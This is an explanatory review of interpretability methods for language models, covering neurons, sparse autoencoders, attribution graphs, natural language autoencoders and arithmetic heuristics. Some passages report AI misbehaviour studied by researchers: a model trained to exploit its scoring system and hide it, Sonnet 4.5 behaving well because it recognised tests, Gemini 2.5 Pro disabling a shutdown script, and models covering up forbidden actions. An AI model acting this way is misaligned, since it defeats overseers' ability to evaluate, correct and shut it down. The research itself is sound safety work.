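He has begun to audit the neurons of Qwen3-32B and provisionally estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard for success all changed.

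The estimate also depends on someone's judgement that a neuron's offshoots are related. People who know that two triggers share a neuron can usually think of a connection between them. A stricter test would mix pairs of triggers from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, and ask judges who don't know which is which whether each pair is related. Following a neuron through training, as he did for some, gives better evidence than looking for a connection afterwards.

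*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model older than InceptionV1, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata grants that early architectures had messy neurons, so this result doesn't settle whether neurons are the right units.

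### Predicting neurons from descriptions

Tigges and colleagues tested for three ways in which neurons might fail as units. Neurons might matter only in large combinations, they might have too many roles for a short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

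The ablation that raised the loss by 2.9% kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. The team found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This strengthens the case for neurons considerably, because a neuron's weak activations have a broader range of triggers. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for voyages in general and for steam engines.

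Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier parts of the network drove each strong firing and which later parts used it, then grouping firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all the effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling whether a passage made the neuron fire or was random text. A model also used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token where it fired strongly. Replacing the real activations with these guesses repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron. The 73% is a share of the restorable damage, so the share of the total damage may be smaller. New text written from the descriptions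 made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The last result is the most persuasive, because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the test compares against random text. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would score almost as well if the neuron also responded to Utah, since random text contains few passages about Utah.

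A high score doesn't prove that a neuron has only one function, either. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into narrower subunits, examined three neurons in Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model. One responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and *DUNE* split it into 24 subunits. The whole neuron still scored 0.93 on a similar automated test. The other two neurons scored 0.64 and 0.79.

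Ordinary neurons in small models can also score much lower. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model to keep only its most active neurons on each token and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe 100 of them. It then used the descriptions to sort 20 new passages per neuron, half of which made the neuron fire. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model therefore scored about 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker describer than a team of current agents, so some of the gap between 0.61 and 0.95 must come from the difference in describers.

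### What neurons write

Most of these tests describe a neuron mainly by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron outputs. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to describe a neuron's output vector in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens in July to find concepts that a model is close to putting into words.

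The J-lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the stream at the end of the model. For one position, this is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Averaging the Jacobians over many positions gives one matrix J for each layer. For a neuron with output vector w, Jw estimates what the neuron's contribution becomes by the last layer. The model's final step then turns Jw into a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens show what the neuron promotes. For a pole with negative activations, the calculation uses −w instead of w.

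One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is clearly polysemantic when judged by these inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John. Its output is simpler, because it adds "John" in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still pass this test if it had one meaning when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because it would never add both at once.

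They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same stream, but it had been in doubt. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from different layers without learning a separate translation for each. The third finding is that facts are distributed over many neurons, though the outputs of those neurons are mostly readable.

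The J-lens has weaknesses that affect these results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The J-lens also expresses everything as tokens, so it is better suited to a neuron that promotes "John" than to one that helps a later attention head keep track of position. A neuron's outputs may be less tidy in ways that no word describes.

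Neurons are useful in practice, but they aren't always the best tool. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

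### The number of neurons behind a prediction

A neuron seldom produces a behaviour alone, so the case for neurons also depends on how many of them an explanation needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

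Some groups of neurons that work together are very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups across many prompts and found a group of six neurons, spread over six layers, behind the choice of the article "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six, plus four neurons that are always on, in the MLPs of those layers barely changed the predictions, with a divergence of 0.053. However, many other prompts remained unexplained, and some may depend on computations that no small group of neurons carries out.

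*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, tested sparsity more broadly. It set Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as the limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token to stay within it. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion weights, and 17 were dense, meaning they have no experts and run every neuron on every token.

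In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
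| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Goodfire's ablation left the shared expert, a small MLP that runs on every token, intact. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule and needs 12% if all of them are ranked together, compared with Goodfire's figure of 7.8%.

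inneratom-ai counted neurons without examining what they mean, so these results don't show that neurons are hard to interpret. A larger model also computes more about each token, so the count would probably rise even if every neuron had exactly one job. But even with a perfect description of each neuron, a list of 286,000 neurons for one token would have much the same fault as the full trace of the arithmetic. Somebody would still have to group the neurons into something shorter, and the six behind "an" are so far an unusually good case. The 2.9% loss also may not be negligible. In the small model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing nearly three-quarters of the training compute.

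The group also pointed out that in mixture-of-experts models, a neuron in an expert looks selective partly because the router sends it only certain tokens. In two such models, the group sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of this apparent selectivity seems to come from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, in which a token's identity has much less influence on where the router sends it.

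### Superposition in the stream

Neurons could be readable even in a model that has superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models with little spare capacity compress features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The stream needs compression far more because many layers of neurons share its limited number of dimensions. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Finally, she notes that VPD found fewer live subcomponents than there were MLP neurons.

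Noise is a serious constraint, as a rough calculation shows. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 1,000 other features are active at full strength, their random overlaps with the direction a neuron reads add up to about √1,000/64, or 0.5, when the real signal is 1. With 100,000 active features, the noise would be about five times the signal. Real directions aren't random, and training can arrange them to interfere less, but the stream can only hold many more features than dimensions if few are active at a time. If features were also packed into the neurons, they would add more noise.

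The toy networks that computed absolute values show that superposition in neurons is possible, but their inputs were independent and approximate answers were good enough. Researchers disagree about whether language models are similar enough to these networks for the result to apply. Turner and colleagues, at Anthropic, still assume that neurons are polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on context.

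Both sides accept that the stream has superposition, which makes a network harder to read even if its neurons are clean. To find how strongly one neuron directly drives another, a researcher multiplies the first neuron's output vector by the second's input weights. Superposition can make the result well above zero by chance. Turner and colleagues warn that such interference weights can connect parts that never act together on real text, and that they would remain even if researchers had a perfect set of features. So a researcher who knew what every neuron represented would still need activations or ablations to find out which connections the model uses.

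### What counts as one job

Much of the disagreement over the 90% comes from how people count a neuron's jobs. The "John" neuron fires on two topics but writes the same thing for both, so it has two jobs or one depending on which is counted. Tigges and colleagues prefer to count circuits, because triggers that look unrelated may serve the same computation. *NeuronScope* (2026) counts meanings by sorting a neuron's firings into clusters, such as causal and prepositional uses of a word, and describing each cluster separately. Those two uses differ in grammar but might have the same effect on the rest of the network.

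What a neuron appears to respond to also depends on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Counting only the strongest activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the small samples he has studied closely aren't arbitrary mixtures. When weaker activations count too, each neuron responds to more related things. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, and cares more about why things share a neuron.

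That is reasonable for deciding whether superposition is the cause, but anyone who wants to use neurons to predict a model's behaviour needs more. "Do it yourself" may have developed from "iy" by sensible steps, but someone who knew only about "iy" would not have predicted it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a unit to account accurately for the model's activity and to remain clear when the text changes, and argues that neither neurons nor the usual learned features fully meet both requirements.

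Researchers have largely not tested how well neuron descriptions hold on different text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters points out that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something new, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. An explanation should also help a researcher predict what the model will do better than the prompt alone does. The 90% estimate needs an independent check too, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to provide one.

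## The case for explaining learned patterns instead of weights

Some researchers would rather begin with the concepts a network represents and the rules it follows, and look at neurons or weights only when that account fails. They argue that complex systems are usually best explained above the level of their smallest parts, that a faithful account of billions of weights would be too long for anyone to grasp, and that higher-level patterns are enough to predict and change what a model does.

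### Weather, brains and weights

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, states the first two premises most bluntly. They point out that meteorologists don't follow single molecules and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They think large networks are systems of the same kind, with huge numbers of parts, countless weak connections, and behaviour that appears only when there are enough parts. They would start from representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. As evidence, they note that removing entire layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact.

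One weakness of the comparison with weather is that molecules are interchangeable and weights aren't. A meteorologist can ignore single molecules and use averages such as temperature and pressure, but training sets each weight separately. Biology is a closer comparison, but biologists work at every level. Sickle-cell disease comes from a change to one letter of one gene, which nobody could have discovered by studying only whole patients. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a different lesson from the life sciences. They agree that studying the pieces separately doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole, and they propose looking for mechanisms as biologists do, by working out how the parts are organised.

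The result about missing layers is also ambiguous, because single components may matter little or the remaining layers may compensate for the missing one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists this compensation, called self-repair, among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a network. Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the parts have no particular functions.

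### The length of an explanation

The weights of a current model fill terabytes, while Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate that a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that anyone could compress the model's behaviour by that factor of a billion. If it were possible, they add, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A shorter account would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

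This argument holds only if an explanation has to reproduce the model. An old telephone directory can be explained in one line, as a list of names in alphabetical order, each followed by a number. Anyone who knows this can use the book, though nobody could work out the numbers from that description. The worry about rare cases is more serious, but it applies to every short explanation, including those in terms of representations. Summing up a model as "tries to please the user" leaves out the exceptions too. Length is a good reason to summarise, but not a reason to choose one level of explanation over another.

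In 2019 the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording concluded that a network trained to recognise objects is much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through the properties it ends up with. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network and how it learns, while the trained network stores its knowledge in millions of weights. They conjectured that brains are similar, with rules of development and learning far simpler than the brains they produce.

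But the code leaves out the data. The same 100 lines could produce a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises tumours, depending on the pictures used to train it. The code explains how a network can come to classify well, but not why a particular network got a particular picture wrong. Explanations from training are more useful when they include the data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The cause appeared to be faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

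That explanation fits in a sentence and mentions no weights. But the investigators only thought to look for such examples after they had read a learned pattern in the model's activations. In the Russian case, the activations represented the user as a Russian speaker before the message reached the word "vodka", its most obvious hint. When the investigators changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

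### Sparse autoencoders

Of the methods for reading such patterns, the sparse autoencoder stays closest to the network's own numbers. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder gives every feature a strength, f₁, f₂ and so on, which is zero for most features on any one input. A decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

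x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The basic version of training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second discourages using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

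Suppose the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. The first two features can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 0.5, so it gives a lower loss. Reducing that strength to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly more, because it adds an error of only 0.0025 and cuts the penalty to 0.495. The penalty thus makes the feature strengths slightly too low. Many later versions avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strengths.

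Training a sparse autoencoder does not label its features, so researchers read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label, much as they do for neurons. The method also assumes that each feature is a single direction, which may not be true of every concept. Still, according to Google DeepMind, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help extract a hidden goal from a model.

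### Dictionary size and lost performance

People who prefer to work from the weights object that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. If a model's activations are near (3, 4) for terriers and near (4, 3) for poodles, a dictionary with room for one dog feature does best with a direction halfway between them. It rebuilds both activations as (3.5, 3.5), with a squared error of 0.5 each. A dictionary with room for two can learn (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rebuild both activations exactly with only one feature active at a time. So the larger dictionary replaces "dog" with "terrier" and "poodle", even if the rest of the network only uses the fact that the animal is a dog.

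Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the network's parts, because the number of parts shouldn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The usual reply is that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same activations at different levels of detail, so "dog" and "terrier" can both be correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. That is fair if the purpose is to learn whether a model represents dogs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to treat each feature as one step of an algorithm, since the number of steps would also change with the dictionary.

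Larger dictionaries split old features, and Google DeepMind reports that they also capture new concepts that smaller dictionaries had left in the reconstruction error. So the error includes concepts the model represents, not just noise.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a real activation with the reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for a single layer, and studying a circuit of features means inserting reconstructions at several. He also complained that papers make the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, where a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is much worse.

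Leo Gao, who has built large sparse autoencoders, mostly agreed with Bushnaq, but also wanted to judge them by how well people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately, and said that nobody really knew how to evaluate the method. Weight-based methods have a similar problem. The important subcomponents in VPD, the weight-splitting method, recovered about 12% of the original training compute. VPD replaced 24 matrices at once, which is a harder test than replacing one activation, but it was tested on a much smaller model.

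Low error wouldn't be enough. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional scenes. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

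A random network is a useful baseline because text itself has patterns, and some of them will survive in almost any network's activations. Cammarata also objects that a sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the original network, and he thinks researchers who study it usually end up ignoring the original. A readable feature shows at most that the activations contain some information. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the feature and see how the network's behaviour responds.

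### From features to causes

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to which. Transcoders, the wide and sparse stand-ins for MLP layers, help with this. A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so the first term of its loss compares its prediction with the real layer's output. The second term is the same as before. Each transcoder feature reads one direction and writes another, as a neuron does.

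Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show how these features together cause a single answer. They replace the MLP layers with transcoders, run one prompt, and keep the attention proportions fixed at the values the original model computed. They also add back the transcoders' errors as separate terms, so that the output matches the original model's. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the errors.

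For example, an earlier feature with strength 3 might write (1, 2), and a later feature might read (0.5, 0.25). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Another earlier feature with strength 2 that writes (−1, 1) contributes 2 × (−0.5 + 0.25) = −0.5. Researchers draw an arrow for each contribution and remove the weak ones until they can read the graph.

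An inactive feature has a strength of zero and contributes nothing, so the graph leaves out chance connections between features that never occur together. These connections make the weights harder to read directly. However, the graph is only valid for one prompt. It also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, and a large error term means that part of the computation remains unexplained.

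Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a good example of a question that an attribution graph can settle. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. Its attribution graph showed that features for "ends in 91" were already active while it read the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote the answer, it drew on its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

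Readers can follow this account without knowing the model's weights. It explains why the answer was 491 instead of 492, but not how the model computed 491. To explain that, researchers need a graph of the calculation, such as the one for addition in an earlier Claude model.

### Natural language autoencoders

The same team had first guessed at the explanation from a description of the model's activations in ordinary English. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in prose instead of using a dictionary of features. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and predicts the original activation from the description.

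Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

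Neither part of this training requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The team therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which brought the explained share to 30–40%. The main training then raised it to 60–80%, with a penalty to keep the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far.

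The summaries are a weak point because the team asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each snippet, which the team admits "leads the witness". So the verbaliser learned from another model's guesses what an account of a model's thoughts should sound like. Later training should discourage guesses that don't help with reconstruction, but it may not remove them all.

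The team tested the descriptions on five kinds of case where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user trait that the text implied. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models in the study, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%. The team also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only a little worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

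Still, many of the verbaliser's statements are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about the general theme are right more often than statements about details, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any one statement is true.

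These checks all concern what the descriptions say about the input text, which anyone can look up. People want to know what the model is thinking, and there is no text to compare that with, so the team tried editing the descriptions instead. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote it to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme as intended.

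Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made a vector in the same way. Adding this vector produced odd numbers more often than adding a random one did, even though the edit contained no numbers. This is decent evidence that the description reflected something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

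A verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, is much less able to add information of its own. The team acknowledges this, and also that a description of one activation can't reveal the algorithm that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's activations at every step, so even a perfectly accurate description of one activation would be incomplete by their standard. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers, which would be closer to a procedure.

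The team also finds it impractical to run the verbaliser on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation.

### Prediction and control

The third premise, that higher-level patterns are enough to predict and change behaviour, has the best evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model was behaving well because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the case to argue for simple methods, since steering had worked better than more complex ones.

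The result shows that the vector affects behaviour, but not that its label is right. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case it would have caused the 8% instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened here. Still, a method can clearly change behaviour in the desired direction without explaining it.

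Natural language autoencoders have done well on a task closer to explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They had taught it about the flaws through documents describing an invented Oxford study. One of the model's habits was to put chocolate in recipes. AI agents had to find the underlying cause of the odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find it even without the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the agents' performance.

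The descriptions didn't help the agents find many more of the individual habits, but they did connect a habit to its cause. Their content also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring system, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not what linked them.

The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which they took as the likely false-alarm rate. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never voiced suspicion. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the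 model had expressed in its writing. A sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long answer.

These results support using learned patterns to find and test hypotheses, but the patterns don't cover everything that the weights might. If a model can't describe the trigger of its own backdoor, a tool built from a copy of that model may miss the trigger too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a more mechanistic method might still detect it.

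### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal to work on problems where it could make measurable progress. Among its reasons, the team said that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested, and that most existing techniques struggled with it. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own.

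Much of that disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. The team had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. It now recommends trying the simplest method first. For instance, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to investigate why the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

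That explanation used no activations, so the change of course counts against dictionaries of features almost as much as against weights. It supports explaining models at a high level more than it supports any particular way of finding the patterns.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they think. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing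 out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These reasons for urgency would favour quick methods even if a full account of the weights were achievable in ten years. But Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind made its decision before the weight and neuron results of 2026, which might have changed its view, but Anthropic's update came after those results.

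Google DeepMind suspects that partial understanding has been so useful because networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour. It suspects they also have a long tail of messy heuristics that matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the heuristics. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, as long as it can limit the harm they might do.

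## The case that the algorithm is a collection of memorised rules

Google DeepMind's team thinks of heuristics as messy additions to an understandable core algorithm. Others suspect that for many tasks there is no such core. On this view, a network that adds numbers contains many narrow rules rather than a procedure for addition. Each rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", slightly raises the scores of some answers. The right answer gets the highest score because the rules that apply raise it the most. The best explanation of such a network would be a list of its rules, because training never produced a general algorithm.

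Arithmetic is a good test of this view because it has short, exact procedures that children learn. If a network adds by rules of thumb instead, we can hardly expect it to write essays by following a neat procedure.

### Finding the rules in arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the components that affect the answer. They ran the model on this problem and on an unrelated one, such as "21 + 17 =", then repeated the first run with one component's activation copied from the second. They measured how far this moved the probabilities from the first answer, 158, towards the second, 38.

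A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position, the equals sign, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network raise the score of the right answer. A probe could predict the answer accurately only at that position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards. Replacing everything outside this circuit with average activations preserved 96% of the model's performance.

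The test behind that figure is more lenient than it sounds, because the circuit still included every MLP layer and the measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the model gets the problem wrong but still gets a nearly perfect result on the measure.

The team then patched single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, and many plots showed clear patterns.

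| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same (in subtraction, this promotes 0) |
| Several results | The answer to a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

To sort the neurons automatically, the team compared the problems that fit a rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the result, they also considered which answers the neuron promotes. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

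A 60% overlap is a demanding standard for a narrow rule but not for a broad one. For example, half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that did not respond to evenness would still overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even".

### How overlapping rules pick out an answer

The range rule in the table leaves 31 candidates for 226 − 68. Suppose three more rules apply: the result is between 130 and 160, it is even, and it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each number gets one point for each rule it satisfies.

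| Candidate | 150–180 | 130–160 | Even | Remainder 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 138 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 gets four points, although none of the rules is specific to that number. In a real network, the rules add different amounts, and there are enough of them that the right answer still gets the highest total when some misfire.

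If this is how the model works, ablating (switching off) a rule should mostly damage the problems it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues found that it did. Ablating all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on matching problems by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and usually reduced it less on other problems. Accuracy on matching problems didn't fall further because other rules still contributed to the right answer, and because some neurons didn't fire on problems that fitted their rule. In another test, the team ablated neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

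The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so a shortage of applicable rules doesn't explain its failures. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

A network might also start with one method and later replace it with another. To check, the team examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of its training, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually, and the ones that survived to the end accounted for most of the model's accuracy at every stage. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. But Pythia never became good at these problems. The finished model got 30% of additions right, 4% of subtractions, 27% of multiplications and 75% of divisions, and half the division answers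 are 0. Its training may therefore be weak evidence of how a model that can do arithmetic learned it.

### Claude's two paths

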